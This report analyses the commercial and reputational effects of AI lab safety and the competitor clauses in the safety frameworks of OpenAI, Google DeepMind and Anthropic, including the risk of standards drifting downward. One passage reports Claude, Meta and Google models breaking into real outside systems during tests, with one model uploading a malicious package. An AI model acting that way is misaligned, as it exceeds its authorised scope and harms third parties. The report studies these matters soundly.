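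Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* argues that OpenAI's coding tool was cheaper than Anthropic's and about as good, yet Anthropic won about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between the two companies. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, at first thought the reason was largely cultural, in that Claude had become fashionable and the backlash against OpenAI had helped. If so, businesses might be choosing an image of responsibility, though being fashionable is different from being safe.

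Kharazian's later explanations focused more on products and prices. By August, OpenAI was growing faster again. In *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026), Kharazian links this to the appeal of OpenAI's new products to developers, and suggests that the price of Anthropic's Fable model and its strict data storage terms had held Anthropic back. Users had also criticised Anthropic for keeping their data for 30 days. A lab can use such records to look for misuse, so customers may sometimes see a safeguard as a reason to leave.

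Performance also explains much of Anthropic's earlier success. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in 2025 and found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among large organisations, months before the Pentagon dispute. Menlo reported that customers moved to the best-performing model even as older ones became cheaper. Coding matters most, since engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October.

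Grok's record is the clearest sign that business customers don't punish weak safeguards for long. Fewer than 2% of Ramp's customers paid xAI in February, shortly after the image scandal. By October, when the company was called SpaceXAI, 6.3% did. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) calls it the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data and credits a good coding product, a popular agent and plenty of computing power. It might have grown faster without the scandal, but any lasting damage was too small to outweigh a better product.

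Ramp's customers are not typical businesses. Many are technology companies, and the figures leave out large corporations that manage expenses with other systems. Those corporations may include some of the most cautious buyers. The table also counts customers rather than revenue. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so a few large buyers who cared about safety could matter more than thousands of small ones who did not.

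Individual users give similar reasons for their choices. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) asked 388 people, recruited mainly from technology forums, how important nine factors had been in choosing a chatbot. Claude stood out for the quality of its answers and Grok for its content policy. Safety was not one of the nine factors, so the survey can't rule it out as a motive. But content filters were among users' most common complaints, so some of them see fewer restrictions as an advantage.

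Customers can easily switch chatbots, which ought to help a lab when a competitor misbehaves. In that survey, 82% of respondents used at least two chatbots. Among businesses that pay OpenAI or Anthropic, 52% pay both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). A customer who already has both products can switch in a day, and can switch back just as quickly when the other company releases a better model.

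### Trust in one lab and trust in AI

Public trust is easier to measure than buyers' motives. The polling company Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust each AI brand "to do the right thing", and collects between 700 and 5,000 responses a month for each brand. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026. The last column below is calculated from those results.

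| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about 45% |

Among people with an opinion, the labs rank roughly as we would expect if people rewarded care. Anthropic is about 20 points ahead of xAI, but only seven ahead of OpenAI, and Gemini ranks highest, probably because people already know Google. Among all adults, trust minus distrust is +8 for Anthropic and +9 for OpenAI. A good safety record can't do much for a lab's reputation among the 73% who have no view of it.

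The contrast between a careful lab and a careless competitor can affect only people who know about both, and many people have not heard of the companies being compared. In Verasight's survey of 1,690 American adults, *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% recognised ChatGPT, but only 51% recognised Claude, 51% Grok and 31% DeepSeek.

Distrust of AI in general is widespread and growing. In a May 2026 Morning Consult survey of 1,048 American adults, 36% did not trust AI at all, up from 27% in August 2025. Another 27% trusted it only a little. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% did not trust AI much or at all. Only 13% of the Morning Consult respondents agreed that AI companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products do.

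The questions about AI and about brands use different scales, so we can't subtract one answer from the other. But Morning Consult also averages trust minus distrust across ten AI brands. That average fell 3.6 points, from 12.1 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. Anthropic's score rose 1.4 points over the full year to April. The gap between the most and least trusted companies is wide, but a careful lab's gain has been small compared with the industry's recent loss.

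Anthropic has a much larger advantage in another poll. The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible brands, placed Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th in May (Axios, 2026). Respondents rate companies they know, so the ranking probably reflects Anthropic's reputation among people who know the company more than its reputation among the public as a whole.

Politics affects OpenAI's reputation more than Anthropic's. Republicans rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, compared with a one-point difference in 2024. For Anthropic the difference was one point, even after its fight with the Trump administration. This suggests that Anthropic's good reputation doesn't come only from Democrats rewarding an opponent of Trump, although that could still explain some of the February downloads.

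### How a lab can rank first with a C+

The best-known comparison of labs' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire, and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

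eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both a C. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed.

Anthropic can come first with a mediocre grade because the experts mark companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other. It led in five of the six areas. But no company got more than a C− on existential safety, which covers plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In the previous index, in December 2025, every company got a D or an F in that area (Fortune, 2025).

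With this kind of grading, an unrestricted competitor can improve a lab's rank but not its grade. If xAI fired its remaining safety staff, Anthropic would still have a C+. The grade is therefore more useful than the rank to anyone who wants to know whether a lab is safe, although the rank is easier to advertise.

eWEEK notes that the index's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, because they also cover matters such as governance and transparency. A lab that publishes little may look worse than it is, because the experts have little to credit. The experts wrote that the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba, neither of which has published a safety framework, largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts.

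The panel also criticised Anthropic for military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Users had rewarded Anthropic in February for its limits on military use, but a few months later the military use it did allow lowered its standing with experts.

### When a safety reputation attracts criticism

A lab that presents itself as the safe one invites scrutiny of that claim. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which states that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Signatories included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants companies to build AI as fast as possible.

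The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, weakening its safety pledges, and using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. The introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The signatories therefore singled out Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, and an openly careless lab could do the same things without being accused of hypocrisy.

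Some signatories have commercial reasons to criticise Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Most of the academics have no such interest. Max Tegmark also signed, although he chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index four months earlier had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because the top-ranked company may still not be safe.

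Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a similar criticism earlier in the year, saying that Anthropic had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Khlaaf argued that the company's policies focused on possible future catastrophes and not enough on harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

Critics could also point to accidents during testing. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model, Claude Mythos 5,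 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems. The three labs had ranked first, third and fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence only up to 3 June. As in the belief-updating example, people who hear about such a failure at several relatively careful labs have more reason to doubt the technology than if it had happened only at xAI.

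Business customers don't appear to have left Anthropic over the break-ins. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic was almost 44% in July, 43.7% in September and 44.8% in October. New models and falling prices also affected sales in those months, so a small loss of trust might not show in these figures.

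## What labs' safety policies say about less careful competitors

A lab can use a competitor's weak safeguards in its risk decisions as well as in its marketing. Williams and colleagues reviewed the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six measured risk partly against competitors' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote that a competitor's weaker safeguards could justify weakening their own. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon only implied this. Williams and colleagues did not count xAI's framework among the six.

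In this report, a competitor clause is a passage that makes a lab's safeguards depend on what other developers do. The labs' frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, so these clauses matter if a competitor builds a model with dangerous abilities and protects it badly. Grok's sexualised images would not trigger any of them, and neither would a criminal chatbot that is much weaker than mainstream products.

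### Where a competitor enters the calculation

| Lab and date of policy | How competitors' models count | Does it permit weaker safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced in February 2026) | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer lacks comparable ones | Yes, under stated conditions |
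| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (kept in April 2026) | Google may accept more risk of misuse, or set lower security, if similar public models have weak protection | Yes |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without it | By implication |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open models | By implication |
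| Amazon, February 2025 | A model is dangerous if it helps more than public research or existing tools do | Only if "tools" includes other AI models |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon take competitors' models into account when they decide whether a model is dangerous at all. Meta's test can give a strange result when two companies release models that could each help the same group carry out the same attack. If either model were removed, the attack would still happen because the group could use the other, so neither model is critical by Meta's test. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

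Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines in succession, when exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of the companies liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they all helped cause.

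Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly define danger without reference to competitors, then consider competitors when choosing safeguards. Google defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model adds to a world without generative AI. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapon, Anthropic's current policy gives as an example baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A separate OpenAI legal-compliance document compares a model's help to beginners with the tools available in 2021. A competitor's new release cannot change any of these baselines. A lab that uses one may still accept a danger because a competitor's model poses it too, but it first has to recognise the danger.

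### OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the other developer

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the most detailed clause, in a section headed "Marginal risk". OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability, which are helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A "High" level of ability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" level opens a new one. If another leading developer reaches either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI could change its own safeguards in that area. It sets itself these conditions:

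1. It must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
2. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

Labs can't easily confirm what a competitor has done. Williams and colleagues point out that labs keep some safeguards secret and that their published test results may exaggerate what a model can do. Labs struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 while it was still trying to determine whether the model needed them. OpenAI doesn't say what evidence about a competitor would be enough.

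A competitor is easiest to check if it publishes its model's weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, because OpenAI could download the model and test it. Neither company was among the twelve that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists as having published a safety policy, so there is less to read about their intentions. It would be much harder for OpenAI to justify relaxing its own safeguards by pointing to a closed model whose safeguards are secret.

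OpenAI also does not define a "meaningful" increase in overall risk. This leaves much to its own judgment, because the effect of weaker safeguards on that risk depends on facts nobody has measured well, such as how criminals choose between models.

The duty to announce a change is probably a stronger restraint. OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had weakened its protection against biological weapons, for example, because another company's was worse. Williams and colleagues warn that this could damage trust in the industry and create legal trouble. A company that has recognised a risk and guarded against it would struggle to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

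OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" is the closest any of these labs comes to a written standard of being better than the worst competitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's model blocks 95% of dangerous requests about biology and a competitor's blocks 20%. OpenAI could cut its own rate to 30% and still keep this promise, even if a third lab blocked 90%, because it would be comparing itself with the developer whose conduct had triggered the clause. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent such a cut.

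OpenAI says the promise is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". It does stop OpenAI from becoming less careful than that developer. But it sets no fixed minimum, so the standard OpenAI must meet falls whenever the competitor's standards fall. Similarly, in the racing example, lab A had to cut its safety sharply after lab B became careless, though A remained the safer of the two.

The clause is narrower than news coverage made it sound. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival lab had already released a similar one. The clause also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI keep some of its own. OpenAI added that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to revise the framework before it built one. Still, Fortune was right that the policy had loosened, because OpenAI had previously said it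 would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

OpenAI's policy also takes competitors into account in a less noticeable passage, which may matter more. Before OpenAI releases a model that crosses a threshold, its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning competitors' models that have crossed the same threshold and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. None of the four conditions applies to this step, so a careless competitor could make a set of safeguards look sufficient from the start, and OpenAI would then have no later reduction to announce. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may summarise or redact it.

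The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

### What Google removed and what it kept

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not compare its models with competitors' models. In the second version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its use of the framework might depend on whether other labs adopted similar measures. Taken literally, this applied to the whole framework.

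Google removed that line in September 2025, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) still lets the company consider competitors when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. For example, if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". The company can also treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what other labs apply to similar models.

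The removal therefore changed less than it first seems to. Google no longer suggests that it might abandon its protocols because others have none, but it can still count a competitor's carelessness in favour of a particular release. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the new version, describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as an improvement but doesn't mention that Google considers competitors' safeguards when making them.

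Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) keeps these passages and applies them more widely. It adds a lower set of thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe, and Google may consider competitors' safeguards at these thresholds too when the danger is misuse. According to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update also raised Google's recommended security for models open to dangerous misuse, which now includes measures against dishonest employees and well-resourced criminal groups.

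For a model that could speed up AI research or escape human control, Google can still judge its protection against theft by how other labs protect similar models. But it does not list competitors' safeguards among the factors it weighs when deciding whether its other measures, such as monitoring the model, are sufficient. This omission makes sense because a model that undermines its own developer does additional damage however careless other labs are, whereas a criminal whom Gemini refuses may be able to get the same help elsewhere.

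### How Anthropic's exception became its starting point

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original version allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and colleagues quote Anthropic's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only to defend the world against that developer, and only in consultation with governments.

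In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this clause with a much broader one. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It now justified this by arguing that its own contribution to the total risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation, but it no longer had to consult any government first. Unlike OpenAI a few months later, it did not promise to remain more careful than the other developer.

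The clause was in a footnote, while the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment" not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the footnote an "escape clause" that made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, and note that the company did not correct the impression that the promise was binding.

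Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the implied promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says that, whatever other companies do, it will at least maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters, access controls and security against theft. The new version did not lower any safeguard already in place.

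Harder measures moved to the list for the industry. The most important is security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights. Google recommends the same level of security for a model that can fully automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's default used to be strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had weak ones. Its default is now weaker safeguards, and it will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

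The old and new policies lead to different results only when Anthropic does not know how strong its competitors' safeguards are. Suppose strong safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and weak ones 3. If Anthropic knows its competitors are at 8, it ends up at 8 under either policy, and if it knows they are at 3, it can go down to 3 under either. If it does not know, the old policy would have kept it at 8 until it had grounds to go lower, while the new one lets it stay at 3 until it has evidence that it should go higher. Labs know so little about each other's safeguards that Anthropic probably won't know in most cases.

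### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix on competitors. It uses three scenarios to set out when Anthropic would hold itself to a higher safety standard. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, defined as those that either could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost or have helped to roughly double the pace of AI progress.

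| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
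| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promise for when Anthropic is in the lead resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, where the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. The promise to copy a better safeguard encourages stronger safeguards, the opposite of a race to the bottom, and Williams and Freund would like other labs to adopt it.

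Anthropic makes no comparable promise for when a competitor is close behind and careless. One such competitor is enough to remove the promise to delay, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant rival. If there were five rivals, and Anthropic had an independent 90% chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have evidence about all five only about 59% of the time. A careful competitor that reveals little about its safeguards would have the same effect as a careless one.

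Anthropic would still have to provide the protections it promises unconditionally. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it judges that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If its small share is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide.

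Anthropic added in April that it might pause even outside the three scenarios, and the July version says that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic also expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but OpenAI makes a firmer commitment by promising to stay ahead of the developer that triggers its clause. Anthropic does, however, have tighter rules than OpenAI about who must approve such a decision.

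### The labs' reasons

Labs mainly argue that they face a collective action problem, in which each would be better off if all were careful but may lose by being careful alone. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI and Google say that one lab's safeguards achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

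Anthropic's argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it. That may be true, but every lab has a motive to believe that it is the more careful one. The argument also holds only if rivals would not slow down much in response to a pause, and the racing models give conflicting results on that.

A conditional promise can also encourage restraint. If competitors know that Anthropic will match careful behaviour, they have less reason to fear that it will take advantage of their restraint. Anthropic says its commitments may help avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom if other developers invest in showing that they are careful. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the promise fails to encourage restraint when a rival does not care or hides what it is doing.

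The other argument is about honesty. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that the old approach had run into three difficulties. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests on biological weapons, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, a single company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. The think tank RAND considers its own highest level of security "currently not possible".

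Anthropic could have kept its promises on paper by defining the higher safeguard levels to be easy to meet, but it says it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund include this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for replacing the policy.

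None of the labs gives cost as a reason in its framework. But safeguards take money and time, as Williams and colleagues observe, and a lab that measures itself against its competitors can save both when they are careless. The stated reasons may still be true, but a competitor clause would benefit a lab even if they were weak.

### What critics reply

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative. They think that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because the company would have had to sacrifice a great deal. A report is much easier to ignore if the company says in it that the risk is unacceptably high but that work will continue.

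They also worry that other companies will imitate Anthropic. Many based their frameworks on Anthropic's, and could now cite its change when they weaken their own promises, without adopting the new reports meant to make up for it. An exception written with careless competitors in mind might then lower standards at labs that had been fairly careful.

They also argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, the company should campaign for it harder than it has. They add that Anthropic could have made more commitments that it can keep however careless its competitors are, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

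The loss of trust is harder to repair. Some people had relied on the pause commitment and felt misled when they learned how conditional it had always been. The organisers of the November statement against Anthropic included weakened pledges among their complaints. For a lab that benefits from its reputation for safety, a promise that turns out to have an exception in a footnote may do more damage than a modest promise would have.

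Even so, Williams and Freund ended up with a more positive view. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they expected that using the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. They therefore prefer that Anthropic dropped the commitment openly. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally.

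Their conclusion is reasonable if Anthropic would never have paused, but nobody can know whether it would have. The old policy at least required the company to justify going ahead. The reports are also mostly Anthropic's account of itself. Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can now request a review at other times.

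### What European rules allow

These frameworks all began as voluntary policies, but the EU now expects developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the models' risks. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet those duties under the AI Act.

According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to let a company use openly released models as a baseline for security, meaning protection against theft. This makes sense because locking up a model achieves little if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. They found it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models in the same way for safety measures, such as refusals and filters. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the review, had been a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the uncertainty is unlikely to come from a careless reading.

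OpenAI left its competitor clause out of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators and published in May 2026. The framework covers OpenAI's duties under the European Code and a Californian law. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently, and it makes no exception for cases where competitors are less careful. OpenAI cites a provision of the Code about "similarly safe or safer" models only as a reason not to update a report, not to weaken any protection.

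On the day it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework therefore still lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's conduct, a possibility that the new document, written to satisfy the law, does not mention. If the two policies conflicted, the legal duties would presumably set the minimum in Europe and California.

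Anthropic has written a separate document for regulators, but Google apparently has not. Google's comparisons with competitors are in the same framework it uses to meet some of its legal duties, so European regulators may have to decide whether to accept those comparisons.

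## Whether safety standards drift towards the worst competitor

The labs' competitor clauses rest on the assumption that a lab adds little risk by weakening its safeguards when a similar model with worse ones is already available. For deliberate misuse, this is true only if the lab's safeguards were already preventing very little harm. It is rarely true of accidents or of AI escaping human control. But there is little public evidence that labs have weakened safeguards because a competitor's were worse. The largest recent changes at OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened safeguards, though American law would have done little to stop the labs from weakening them.

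### What a lab would have to know

According to Williams and colleagues, the lab must determine three things: that the competitor's model has passed a danger threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the lab's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If the lab is 80% sure of each, and the uncertainties are independent, it is only 51% sure of all three.

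The most serious mistakes a lab can make here are overestimating a competitor's model and overlooking some of its safeguards, because both favour weaker safeguards. Underestimating the model does less harm, since the lab then keeps its own protections. But the lab saves money if it concludes that the competitor is dangerous and careless, and Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could bias its judgment.

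The total risk from misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, even when the models are equally capable.

Criminals may not know which model would help them most and use the most famous one instead. If its developer weakens the safeguards, they get help they would not have looked for elsewhere. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, from which criminals might learn about the competitor's model. OpenAI's own safeguards would then matter less, but only because the competitor's model had become more dangerous.

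Switching models is usually easy, but running a downloaded model can take expensive hardware and some skill. Criminals may also benefit from using two models with different strengths. One might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the software for it, so a second poorly protected model can help them even if the first is just as good overall.

### How much harm a weaker filter adds

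Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad actors make 1,000 harmful requests a month. They send 800 to a lab that blocks 95%, so 40 succeed. They send the other 200 to a rival that blocks 40%, so 120 succeed, for a total of 160.

The lab then lowers its blocking rate to 45%, which is still higher than the rival's. Of its 800 requests, 440 succeed, and the total rises to 560. The number of successful requests has more than tripled, even though the lab has kept its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", as OpenAI promises to do.

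If every bad actor had already switched to the rival, and those it refused gave up, 600 requests would have succeeded before the change and no more than 600 after it. If those it refused tried the lab next, the change would again affect how many requests succeeded.

| Where bad actors send their requests | Successes when the lab blocks 95% | Successes when the lab blocks 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 800 to the lab, 200 to the rival | 160 | 560 |
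| All to the rival | 600 | 600 |
| All to the rival, then to the lab if refused | 620 | 820 |

The added harm depends on how many harmful requests still reach the lab, because each is now 50 percentage points more likely to succeed. A lab can partly check this number in its own records. If it still blocks large numbers of harmful requests, many bad actors have not switched or are trying both models, so its safeguards probably still matter.

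For fraud, Rapid7 and Hughes and colleagues provide evidence that criminals use mainstream products directly, which suggests that the first row is closer to reality. There is no comparable public evidence for biological weapons. The few people who would attempt such an attack may search harder for an unprotected model than an ordinary fraudster does, which would make the competitor's model more relevant. But a single additional success could be catastrophic, so a lab would need to be much surer than with fraud that its safeguards made no difference.

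### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about switching doesn't apply to accidents, because their victims are not looking for a dangerous model. Someone who gets bad medical advice from ChatGPT might not have got it from a competitor. Williams and colleagues give this example, as well as chatbots that assist suicide attempts or worsen a user's mental health. The total harm from accidents depends on how many people use poorly protected models, so it rises when a popular model becomes less safe.

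Weaker safeguards can harm many people even if each user faces little risk. If they seriously harmed one more person each week for every million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, that would be 800 more people a week, however many a competitor was already harming.

Loss of control fits the argument even less well. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster, a second model with the same independent risk raises the total to 1.99%, almost double. The models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. But labs train their models in similar ways, so the same flaw might cause both to fail in the same circumstances, and the second would then add less risk.

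A lab's marginal risk can look smallest when the total risk is greatest. If each of five labs independently has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first four together create a 93.75% chance, and the fifth raises it to 96.9%, an increase of about three percentage points. Each of the five could truthfully say that it adds only three points to the risk from the others, although each would be intolerably dangerous on its own.

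### Sudden drift

Standards could fall suddenly if one developer abandons its safeguards and several others respond at once. Suppose four labs block 95% of dangerous requests and a fifth releases a comparable model that blocks 40%. If each of the four has a policy of being slightly safer than the least careful developer, all four could drop to 45% without waiting for one another. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry.

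A developer can start this process without being reckless. If a model is below Meta's critical threshold, Meta considers its benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta may therefore accept weaker safeguards on a model it considers especially useful. Another lab could then cite that model to justify weakening its own safeguards, even if its model offered fewer benefits.

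OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" a competitor's conduct would slow such a drift. Embarrassment would too, since no lab wants to be the first to announce weaker protection against biological weapons. But after one lab has announced this, it is easier for the next lab to do the same.

### Gradual drift

A slower decline in standards can happen without a careless competitor. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) explains that this depends on what labs compare their models with. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every new model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

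For example, suppose a lab will not release a model that raises the risk of some catastrophe by more than 10%, and each new model on the market raises it by 5%. With a post-AI baseline, every release passes, and after ten releases the risk is 63% higher than it was without AI. With a pre-AI baseline, the second release fails, because two successive increases of 5% raise the risk by 10.25%.

The post-AI baseline can move quickly. Moonshot's openly released Kimi models went from 33% to 81% on a hacking test between one version and the next. A lab that compared its own model with the best one available for download would have found a much smaller marginal risk after that release, even if its own model had not changed.

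The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, calls this problem "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) and warns that small increases in risk could compound into a large one. Its members include all six companies whose frameworks measure risk partly against competitors' models.

The total risk also grows faster when there are more labs. If ten labs each raise it by 1% a month, it rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. Each lab can also keep its increases small by releasing models more often and improving them less each time. A limit on the risk that each release adds therefore doesn't limit how fast the total grows.

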